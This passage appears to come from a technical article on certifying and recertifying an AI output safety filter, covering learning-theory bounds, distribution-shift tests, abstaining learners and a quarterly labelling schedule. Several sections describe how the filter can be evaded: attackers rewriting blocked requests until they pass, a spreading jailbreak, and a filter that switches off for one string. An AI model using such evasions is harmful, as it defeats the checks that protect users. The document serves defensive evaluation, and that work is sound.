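For the proof, suppose the class contained 2^(m+1) classifiers, each pair of which disagreed on more than a share γ of the outputs. Any m outputs can be labelled in at most 2^m ways, and a learner gives one answer for each labelling. That answer can be within γ/2 of at most one of the classifiers that produce those labels. If the correct classifier is chosen uniformly at random from the 2^(m+1), the learner is therefore more than γ/2 away at least half the time, and its expected error is at least γ/4.

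A specialist can therefore have a low error on a pool only if the class has fewer than 2^(m+1) clearly different classifiers there. By the birthday argument, such a specialist exists for a typical pool. The learner's own labels make up a random half of the pool, so a classifier that fits them all is unlikely to make many errors on the other half. The usual VC proof works the same way but has to consider every labelling of the pool, whereas here fewer than 2^(m+1) representatives are enough.

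For m = 100 and η = 0.1, the formula requires about 26 million labels. Much of that comes from rounding in the last line of the proof. The line before it gives an expected error of at most

128 · ε(D, m) + [ 32m(m − 1) + 96(m + 2) ln 2 + 96 ] / n

after n labels, for which about 3.2 million are enough. Nearly all of these come from the first term in the brackets, which is the cost of the birthday argument. The representatives account for only about 2% of the total.

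The factor of 128 is a bigger limitation. With η at 0.1, the guarantee is better than random guessing only if the certifiable error is below about 0.3%. At a tolerance of 10%, the explicit VC bound used earlier requires 26 million labels when the VC dimension is about 87,000. For classes with a lower VC dimension, that bound requires fewer labels, and it doesn't multiply the error. The new result is more useful for very rich classes on easy traffic, if someone can show that the certifiable error is low.

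Dughmi and Pour say they asked GPT-5.6 Pro to prove this theorem. The model's first proof required an extra factor of ln(1/η), and further exchanges led to a version without it. They wrote and checked all the final proofs themselves.

### Moving the cost to unlabelled data

The birthday argument concerns only which outputs occur and how often. It gives no reason why all of order m² examples should need labels, and in their second paper Dughmi and Pour show that they don't. A learner with

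m labels and 2m(m + 1)/η unlabelled examples

has an expected error of at most ε(D, m) + η. For m = 100 and η = 0.1, this takes 100 labels and 202,000 unlabelled outputs, about a fifth of the company's log.

The learner pools the unlabelled outputs, the labelled ones and the new output it has to classify. It then treats the uniform distribution over this pool as the true distribution of outputs. Because that distribution is known exactly, the learner can, in principle, compute the best algorithm for it that uses m labels. It runs that algorithm on the actual labelled outputs and uses the result to classify the new output. For the next output, it starts again with a new pool.

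This works because the new output and the labelled ones are a random selection from the pool. They differ from independent draws only in that none can repeat. With 202,101 outputs in the pool, 101 independent draws would include a repeat at most 2.5% of the time. This birthday argument limits the specialist's error on the pool. The learner uses the best method for that pool, so it does at least as well there as the specialist. This is also why the learner's error has no factor of e or 128 in front.

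The next table compares the guarantees for m = 100 and η = 0.1.

| Learner | Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples | Expected error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-inclusion graph | 272,000 | 0 | 2.72 ε(D, 100) + 0.1 |
| Any consistent classifier from the class | 26 million | 0 | 128 ε(D, 100) + 0.1 |
| Best learner for the pool | 100 | 202,000 | ε(D, 100) + 0.1 |

The guarantee in the last row is weaker than it looks, because ε(D, 100) is the error that a certifier can confirm from 100 unlabelled outputs, not from 202,000. In the example with a million outputs and 1,000 exceptions, that value is at least about 5%, so the guaranteed error bound is at least 15%, even though a learner that always repeats the majority label is wrong on only 0.1% of outputs. The definition gives the certifier and the specialist the same number of examples. A certifier with the whole log could confirm a lower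 error, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that lower error.

The best learner for the pool is also extremely hard to find. Dughmi and Pour describe it with a larger version of the one-inclusion graph, in which the learner sees only m labels. For every choice of m outputs from the pool, and every set of labels that the class allows for them, the learner has to decide how to label the rest. It must balance these decisions so that no possible labelling of the pool leads to too many errors. There are more than 10³⁷² ways to choose 100 outputs from a pool of this size, and Dughmi and Pour know of no general method that avoids such a search.

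### Why practical learners cannot have this saving

A shortcut might still exist, so Dughmi and Pour studied the kind of computation that developers can do. Their learners can access the hypothesis class only through an oracle. A learner can give the oracle any set of labelled outputs, including ones with invented labels, and the oracle returns a classifier that makes the fewest errors on them. This is empirical risk minimisation in the agnostic setting, and it is roughly what training does. The number of queries must be bounded by some polynomial in m.

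No learner of this kind can be relatively smart if its number of labels grows substantially more slowly than m². This is true however much unlabelled data the learner has, and even if it knows the marginal exactly, so the limit must come from something other than missing information about the marginal.

Suppose again that there are a million equally likely outputs. Dughmi and Pour's proof uses a class containing every classifier that gives at least 95% of them the same label, plus one more classifier, f, whose labels are random. A learner that knows f needs few labels, because it only has to choose among f, "always harmful" and "always harmless". One of these always agrees with the correct classifier on at least 95% of the outputs.

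A learner that knows the class only through the oracle must first find f. This oracle breaks ties against f, so a query reveals f only if f makes fewer errors on it than every other classifier does.

Hardly any labellings could pass this test on a given query. Suppose two labellings, g and g′, both did, and that they agreed on at most 50,000 outputs. We can then build two other classifiers that both copy g and g′ where they agree. On all remaining outputs, one answers 0 and the other answers 1. Both belong to the class, since each differs from a constant answer on at most 50,000 outputs. On every output, the new classifiers together give the same pair of labels as g and g′, so the two pairs make the same total number of errors on the query. Therefore g and g′ cannot both be strictly better than everything else in the class.

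All the labellings that a query could reveal must therefore agree with one another on more than 50,000 outputs. That sounds like a weak condition, since two random labellings agree on about half a million. But it has to hold for every pair in the collection, and a combinatorial theorem shows that such a collection can contain only a tiny share of all labellings. If M is the permitted number of exceptions and the learner already has labels for s of the n outputs, the chance that a given query reveals f is at most

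exp( −(M − s)² / (2(n − s)) ).

With 10,000 labels in this example, the chance is below 1 in 10³⁵⁰.

Choosing queries in response to earlier answers doesn't help. Until the oracle returns f, none of its answers depend on the labels of f that the learner hasn't seen. Each new query is therefore no better than one chosen at the start, and the queries' chances of success add up. Even a billion billion queries would almost certainly fail. The learner then has to guess the labels that f gives to unseen outputs, and for some choice of f its expected error is about 49.5%.

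In their theorem, Dughmi and Pour let n grow and the share of exceptions shrink towards zero. Slightly more than √n draws are then enough to certify that a specialist that knows f has low error, but the oracle learner needs nearly n labels to succeed.

A developer who has to use this kind of computation therefore needs close to m² labels in general, however much unlabelled data is available. With on the order of m² labels, a single query is enough and no unlabelled data is needed, because the guarantee above then holds for any consistent classifier. The barrier also doesn't apply to methods that use the structure of a particular class. A developer who can read f from the description of the class doesn't need an oracle. For thresholds on a harm score, for instance, the classifier that splits the uncertain outputs in half is easy to find. Nobody has shown that filters built on language models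 have a structure that allows a similar shortcut.

### When only some marginals are possible

So far, a certifier has had to be sound for every marginal. The company might know more about its traffic, for example that it always comes from one of a few products. A certifier then has fewer marginals to rule out and can confirm lower error rates, which makes the standard of comparison harder to meet.

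Dughmi and Pour construct a case in which every output is tagged with the name of its marginal. A learner that uses the tags can identify the whole marginal from one output and switch to the right specialist. The one-inclusion graph and ordinary consistent learners don't use the tags, and no number of labels makes them relatively smart here. A safety filter might do something similar if its developers never specified which product a response came from, although the distribution is seldom so easy to identify in real traffic.

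For other families of marginals, no learner is relatively smart. Dughmi and Pour show that expanding one such family to include every marginal makes a relatively smart learner possible, because certifiers then have to rule out more possibilities and can confirm less. In ordinary PAC learning, by contrast, allowing more marginals never makes the task easier.

### Applying the results to a deployed filter

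The theorems hold only in the realizable setting. Safety filters rarely fit that setting, and human labelling errors make it even less realistic. If people wrongly mark one harmless output in a thousand as harmful, a training set of 26 million labels would contain about 26,000 mistakes. The class might then contain no classifier that fits all the labels, and a consistent learner would have nothing to return. Dughmi and Pour prove no corresponding result for the agnostic setting.

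The guarantees also bound the expected error, averaged over all the training samples the company might have drawn. By Markov's inequality, an expected error of 1% implies only that the error is at most 20% with 95% confidence. Dughmi and Pour note that standard arguments turn their results into ordinary PAC guarantees, but this takes more labels.

Both learners need far more data when harm is rare. An η of 0.1 allows errors on 10% of all outputs, while only 0.1% of the company's outputs are harmful. To keep η within the 0.01% limit on the miss frequency, the learner with 100 labels would need 202 million unlabelled outputs, about 200 times the size of the log, and a consistent learner would need 26 billion labels. Even with that many unlabelled outputs, the first learner's 100 random labels would have only about a 10% chance of including any harmful output, so the certifiable error ε(D, 100)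 would probably be far above the limit.

The held-out test with 179 harmful examples stays the same. A relatively smart learner would also have to pass it, because the theorem compares the learner with the best certifiable specialist but doesn't establish how good that specialist is on the company's traffic.

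## Checking that deployment still matches the certificate

The held-out test covers only the distribution the company sampled. As the traffic changes, a certificate on overall error weakens gradually, but a certificate on the miss rate can fail after a change too small for most monitoring to detect.

### How little change it takes

Suppose the deployment distribution moves by a total variation distance of τ, so that no event's probability changes by more than τ. A wrong mark is one such event, so the overall error rate can rise by at most τ. If τ is 2%, a certified error rate of at most 1% becomes at most 3%.

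The miss rate is a share of the harmful outputs alone, so it can rise by as much as

τ / prevalence.

At the company's prevalence of 0.1%, a τ of 0.1% is enough to replace every harmful output with a new kind that the filter always misses. A much smaller τ is enough to break the 10% limit. If 51 of the 950 harmful outputs per million that the filter catches are replaced by 51 that it misses, the miss rate rises from 5% to 10.1%, with a τ of only 0.0051%. The effect is nearly the same when new harmful outputs replace harmless ones. A jailbreak that spreads on a forum and produces 56 missed outputs per million would raise the miss rate to 106 in 1,056, or just over 10%.

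### What fresh unlabelled outputs can show

Deployment already produces new outputs, so the company would like to compare them with the old log and keep the certificate if the two look alike. Comparing them in every respect is infeasible. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, recall that even checking whether n-bit strings are uniformly distributed takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, and that for continuous data no finite number is enough.

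They therefore compare only the statistics that a chosen class of classifiers F can compute. The distance between the old distribution P and the new one Q is then

dist_F(P, Q) = the largest value of | P(f flags x) − Q(f flags x) | over all f in F.

If F has VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² unlabelled outputs are enough to distinguish a distance of zero from a distance greater than ε. At an ε of 1%, that is about 10 million outputs for a VC dimension of 1,000, ignoring constants. For a class as rich as a modern guardrail model, with a VC dimension of perhaps a trillion, it is about 10¹⁶ outputs.

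The bound can be much lower on easy traffic. Bun and colleagues replace the VC dimension with the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random labels on m outputs from the reference distribution. If this complexity is at most ε/16, about m outputs plus a term of order ln(1/δ)/ε² are enough. If it is above 4ε, any tester needs at least on the order of √m outputs, again by the birthday argument. Some classifier in F can partly separate two random halves of the m outputs, so a system that produced only one half would be far from the reference. But fewer than about √m draws would contain no repeats to reveal the difference.

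The simplest statistic is the share of outputs that the filter flags. If 51 missed outputs per million replace 51 caught ones, the filter flags 4,949 outputs per million instead of 5,000. The number of flagged outputs in two logs of a million differs by about 100 through chance. Even if the company knew the old rate exactly, it would need about 12 million new outputs for an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the new misses instead replace harmless outputs that the filter also passed, the flag rate doesn't change.

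Rare features are more revealing. Suppose a phrase never occurs in the old log but occurs 35 times in a new log of the same size. If its true rate had stayed the same, the chance of all 35 falling in the new log would be 1 in 2³⁵. That is significant at the 5% level even after correcting for a billion candidate phrases, provided the 35 outputs are independent and don't all come from one user. People still have to read the outputs to find out whether they are harmful.

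### From a similar marginal to a similar error

A match on unlabelled statistics supports the old certificate only under an assumption about labels. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard bound for a classifier h and a class F:

new error ≤ old error + λ + disc.

Here disc, the discrepancy, is the largest increase, from old outputs to new, in how often h disagrees with any one classifier in F. λ is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that a single classifier in F can reach. The proof of the bound uses the classifier f that reaches λ. On new outputs, h's error rate is at most f's error rate plus the rate at which h and f disagree. That disagreement rate is at most disc higher than on the old outputs, where h and f disagree only when at least one of them is wrong.

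The company can estimate the old error from its labels and disc from unlabelled outputs, but in general it can't estimate λ without new labels. It could limit λ by including in F a filter that passes everything, because λ is then at most the sum of the old and new prevalences of harm. If harm is still as rare as before, that sum is 0.2%, so λ adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the bound on overall error. But harmful outputs would be only 0.1% of all outputs, so the classifier could miss every one of them and still meet the bound.

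Stavropoulos also proposes replacing two of the three terms with the shift multiaccuracy error. This is the largest value, over all f in F, of the rate at which h and f disagree on new outputs minus the old error of f. The new error is at most this number plus λ. For training, this removes the old error of the best classifier in the class from the guarantee. λ remains because any method that uses only unlabelled new outputs needs some control over how the old and new labels relate.

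### Reweighting the old labels

If the labelling rule is the same and only the mix of outputs has changed, the company may be able to reuse its old labels. Let w(x) be the ratio of the new density to the old one at x. The estimate

R̂ = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(x_i),

where ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, is right on average for the new distribution. If no weight exceeds B, its variance is at most B times the new error divided by n, so when errors are rare it takes up to B times as many labels as a fresh sample. For a clean sample the exact count follows from the zero-error formula, because errors that make up a share ε of the new outputs make up at least ε/B of the old ones. With B at 5, certifying 1% takes 1,497 labels instead of 299. Hoeffding's inequality would charge a factor of B² instead.

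The company can multiply the old limit by B even if it doesn't know the weights. For example, if no kind of harmful output has become more than twice as common among harmful outputs, B is 2, and a 10% limit on the miss rate becomes 20%.

A new kind of harm has no such B, because its old density was zero and the old labels give no information about it. Stavropoulos also warns that choosing the weights to make the two samples look alike can raise λ by any amount without the developer being able to see it.

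A change in the labelling rule is even harder to detect. Suppose the company decides that instructions for a certain drug, which it used to allow, now count as harmful. If users ask the same questions and the model gives the same answers, the distribution of unlabelled outputs stays the same, so no test on those outputs can detect the change, however many there are. The company knows about its own decision, but it may not know that a piece of chemistry has acquired a dangerous use. Only people who label new outputs using current knowledge would find that out.

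### Procedures that may refuse

Some learning procedures include these checks in the guarantee. They may return no answer when the data look wrong, but any answer they do return must be accurate.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced the first of these, testable learning, in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022). Many efficient learners work only if the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. In the agnostic setting, a developer can't easily tell when such a learner has failed. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) points out that nobody knows the best classifier's error in advance, so there is nothing to compare the result with. A testable learner receives labelled examples and either rejects them or returns a classifier whose error is within ε of the lowest in the class. It must accept with high probability when the inputs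 follow the assumed distribution. Dughmi and Pour's sound certifiers are a version of these testers that returns an error estimate instead of a yes or no.

A typical testable learner checks that the averages of products of a few features match the assumed distribution, then fits a polynomial to the labels. For filters that compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, Bun and colleagues report a running time of about

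k^(1/ε²)

with k features, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. With 999 features and an ε of 10%, that is around 10³⁰⁰ steps. The framework also assumes that training and deployment share one distribution, so it checks the assumption behind a learner and not whether traffic has moved.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan extended testable learning to traffic whose distribution changes in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (TDS learning, 2023). The learner receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new. It must accept if the two marginals are identical, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have low error on the new distribution. The paper proves that no such learner can guarantee an error better than a constant times λ, plus ε. It also shows that some classes, such as convex sets under a Gaussian distribution, can be learned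 efficiently in the ordinary setting but not in TDS learning.

The usual algorithm trains a classifier on the old data, multiplies its marks by products of a few features, and compares the averages on old and new outputs. It rejects if any average has moved too far. This works for classes in which every classifier fits tightly between two low-degree polynomials, because matching averages then keep the trained classifier's disagreement with each classifier in the class about the same on old and new outputs. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) extends the method to shapes that depend on only a few directions in the input.

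Stavropoulos gives the first general account of how many examples TDS learning needs, for a version that requires a low shift multiaccuracy error. If m examples bring the Rademacher complexity down to ε, about m times a power of 1/ε are enough, and at least on the order of √m are necessary under mild conditions. For weighted sums of 999 features at an ε of 10%, m is roughly 100,000. So the number of examples is moderate, and the obstacle is computation. Algorithms that use only averages over the data, as most common methods do, need time that grows at least like k^(1/ε), up to a constant in the exponent, even when the old inputs are normally distributed.

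A more basic problem for a deployed filter is that the definition guarantees acceptance only when nothing has changed. Real traffic always changes a little, so a learner could reject every real log and still satisfy the definition.

Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser proposed a finer kind of refusal in 2020, called PQ learning, where the learner abstains on single outputs. It returns a classifier h and a selector g that decides which outputs h should mark. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the two requirements:

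- the selector turns away at most a share ε of old outputs;
- at most a share ε of new outputs are both accepted by the selector and marked wrongly.

The new distribution can be anything, but the same perfect classifier must label both.

To meet these requirements, a learner can start with a classifier h that fits all the old labels. It then looks for another classifier that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new sample, sets aside the outputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search on the rest. Each round removes at least ε of the new sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The learner stops when it finds no such classifier. The true classifier also fits the old labels, so among the remaining outputs it can disagree with h on at most ε of the new sample. By a standard VC argument, on the order of d/ε² old labels and as many new unlabelled outputs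 are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. If d is 1,000, that is 10 million of each at an ε of 1%, and 100 billion at the 0.01% that matters for rare harm.

The search may also be computationally infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm relies on an oracle for empirical risk minimisation, which Klivans and colleagues note is NP-hard even for very simple classes. They also prove that, when the old distribution can be anything, PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard up to a polynomial factor. A TDS learner that rejects after m examples has distinguished the old sample from the new one, so it yields a rule for identifying which sample a single output came from that beats chance by about 1/m. Their reduction combines many such rules to divide the inputs into three kinds of region: those where the TDS learner accepts, those that contain almost only old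 outputs, and those that contain almost only new outputs, which the selector rejects. TDS learning is therefore computationally hard even for weighted sums of features, unless the old distribution is well behaved or the learner can request labels on inputs it chooses.

Abstention is a sensible design for a filter even without the theorem. The company could send the 1,000 least familiar outputs in every million to a human reviewer. That would catch some new kinds of harm, but how many depends on how unfamiliar the model that measures familiarity rates them.

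### Inputs that attackers choose

An attacker can take a request that the filter blocks and rewrite it until it passes. Theoretical work models this with a set U(x) of permitted rewrites for each input x. A classifier makes a robust error on x if it mislabels at least one member of U(x).

Unlabelled data helps more here than in ordinary learning. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, show that the number of labels depends on a dimension VC_U, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while keeping each label constant over all rewrites. This is never larger than the VC dimension. For weighted sums of 999 features on inputs of length at most 1, where a rewrite can move an input by up to 0.1, VC_U is about 100 and the VC dimension is 1,000. In the realizable setting, robust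 learning takes on the order of

( VC_U + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

labels, up to logarithmic factors, together with as many unlabelled examples as a fully supervised learner would need labelled ones. Some classes need only a constant number of labels this way, although a supervised learner needs as many as one likes.

The method treats a classifier as undefined wherever a rewrite could change its output, which makes the class of classifiers simpler. It learns an ordinary classifier from the few labelled examples and uses it to label the unlabelled ones. Then it trains a robust classifier on those machine labels. The first classifier may be easy to fool, but it only has to be right on the unaltered examples.

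The method saves fewer labels when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best robust error in the class is η, the method reaches 3η + ε with on the order of VC_U/ε² labels. For example, if the best filter has a robust error of 2%, the guarantee is 6% plus ε. The number of labels needed to reach η + ε depends on the larger dimension that limits supervised learners, even if the learner knows the marginal distribution exactly.

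To certify a finished filter against rewrites, we also need to know how many times the certifier must run it. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a certifier who can submit inputs to a classifier and see only the labels it returns. Estimating ordinary error to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples and as many runs. Certifying robust error can take the same number of samples and runs, or be impossible, depending on the shape of U(x), the set of allowed rewrites of x.

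The examples use classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line. If the rewrites of a point fill a diamond around it, checking the point and the four corners is enough, because any line that cuts the diamond separates at least one corner from the centre. If they fill a disc, no finite number of runs can distinguish a line that barely cuts the disc from one that barely misses it. This problem goes away if the certifier may also count rewrites in a slightly larger disc, because it can then test the corners of a polygon that contains the original disc and fits inside the larger one. If the larger disc's radius is 1% greater, 23 corners are enough.

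Tolerance doesn't help certify a classifier that behaves differently at one isolated point. Classifiers that flag exactly one point form a class with VC dimension 1, but nobody can certify them because the flagged point may always be one the certifier didn't try. A filter that switches off for one particular string of characters would be an example.

Testers can at least list text rewrites. If they choose in advance 1,000 rewriting methods that preserve the harm, the company can run the filter on all 1,000 versions of each of 29 harmful outputs. That takes 29,000 runs but no more labels than before. If the filter catches every version, then with 95% confidence at most 10% of harmful outputs have a listed rewrite that gets through. The certificate doesn't cover rewrites that aren't on the list.

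### Good averages and regions of failure

A filter can do well on average and still fail on a whole kind of harm. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for such failures in three filters they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. These filters turn each text into a long list of numbers and score it using a weighted sum of those numbers. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the lists that came from known harmful texts. The lowest score in a box is always at one particular corner, so a single calculation shows whether everything inside scores above the threshold.

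No filter passed with any of the boxes tried. That alone is weak evidence, because a box in thousands of dimensions is mostly empty and its worst corner may not correspond to any text. The scores of the harmful texts themselves are stronger evidence. The Llama filter caught all 100 harmful records in its evaluation set, but at least one of the 10,000 harmful records used to draw the boxes scored 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. The other two filters also scored some of these records far below their thresholds.

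The two results are compatible. If the 100 records are a random sample, catching all of them shows only that the miss rate is below 3% with 95% confidence, which allows nearly 300 misses in 10,000. Kezins and colleagues mention several misses but don't report the total. In one of the two exchanges they print, the hateful text is in the prompt and the response is innocuous, so some low scores may reflect doubtful labels.

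The company's miss rate could rise even if the filter stays the same and no new kind of harm appears. Suppose its 50 misses are all of one kind, and the filter catches nothing of that kind. If that kind becomes three times as common, the filter misses 150 of 1,100 harmful outputs, or 13.6%. The company could learn which increases to watch for by reading the misses from each test and counting them by kind.

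### A recertification schedule

Since no test on unlabelled outputs can rule out a change of 51 in a million, the company has to collect fresh labels from time to time. It can do this on a regular schedule, with extra rounds in response to particular events.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| End of a quarter | Planned round |
| New model weights, system prompt, decoding settings or filter threshold | Old certificate lapses; new round on the changed system's outputs |
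| New definition of harm | Old certificate lapses; new round with labels under the new definition |
| A phrase absent from the last certified log appears 35 times | Read those outputs; extra round if the filter passes harmful ones |
| Ten or more misses in a week among the highest-scored unflagged outputs | Extra round |

The last trigger needs no additional labels. Each stratified test already requires labels for all 5,000 flagged outputs and the 10,000 highest-scored unflagged ones. The company can label these as they arrive, about 1,150 a week, using the previous quarter's score cut-off to select the unflagged ones. If 48 misses per quarter are normal, the weekly average is between three and four, and ten or more in a week would occur by chance only about once in 200 weeks.

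The company divides the 5% failure probability among all the rounds it may hold in a year, as with repeated looks at one sample. If it instead allowed 5% in each of six rounds, the chance of at least one false certificate could reach 26%. The table assumes that every quarter's log has a million outputs and resembles the original, with 48 of the 50 misses among the highest-scored unflagged outputs.

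| Plan | δ per round | Misses allowed in the tail sample | Labels per round | Chance of passing every planned round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 5% | 0 | 66,000 | 90% |
| Four rounds | 1.25% | 0 | 89,000 | 55% |
| Four rounds | 1.25% | 1 | 123,000 | 92% |
| Four rounds and two in reserve | 0.83% | 1 | 131,000 | 91% |

A test that a good filter passes 86% of the time is a poor basis for a yearly plan, because the filter will probably fail at least one round in every two years. Allowing one miss in the tail fixes this but takes 34,000 more labels per round. Providing for two reserve rounds adds only about 8,000 labels per planned round. The company can use the reserve rounds after a trigger or to retest a repaired filter. The last plan takes about 525,000 labels a year, or 8,750 hours at one minute each, plus 131,000 labels for every reserve round.

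These certificates cover the quarter that just ended. If the traffic changes the day after a round, up to three months of outputs may go through the filter before the next planned round, so a company with a fast-changing system might prefer shorter, more frequent rounds. After each round, the company can use the labels to train the next version of the filter, which then needs a fresh sample.
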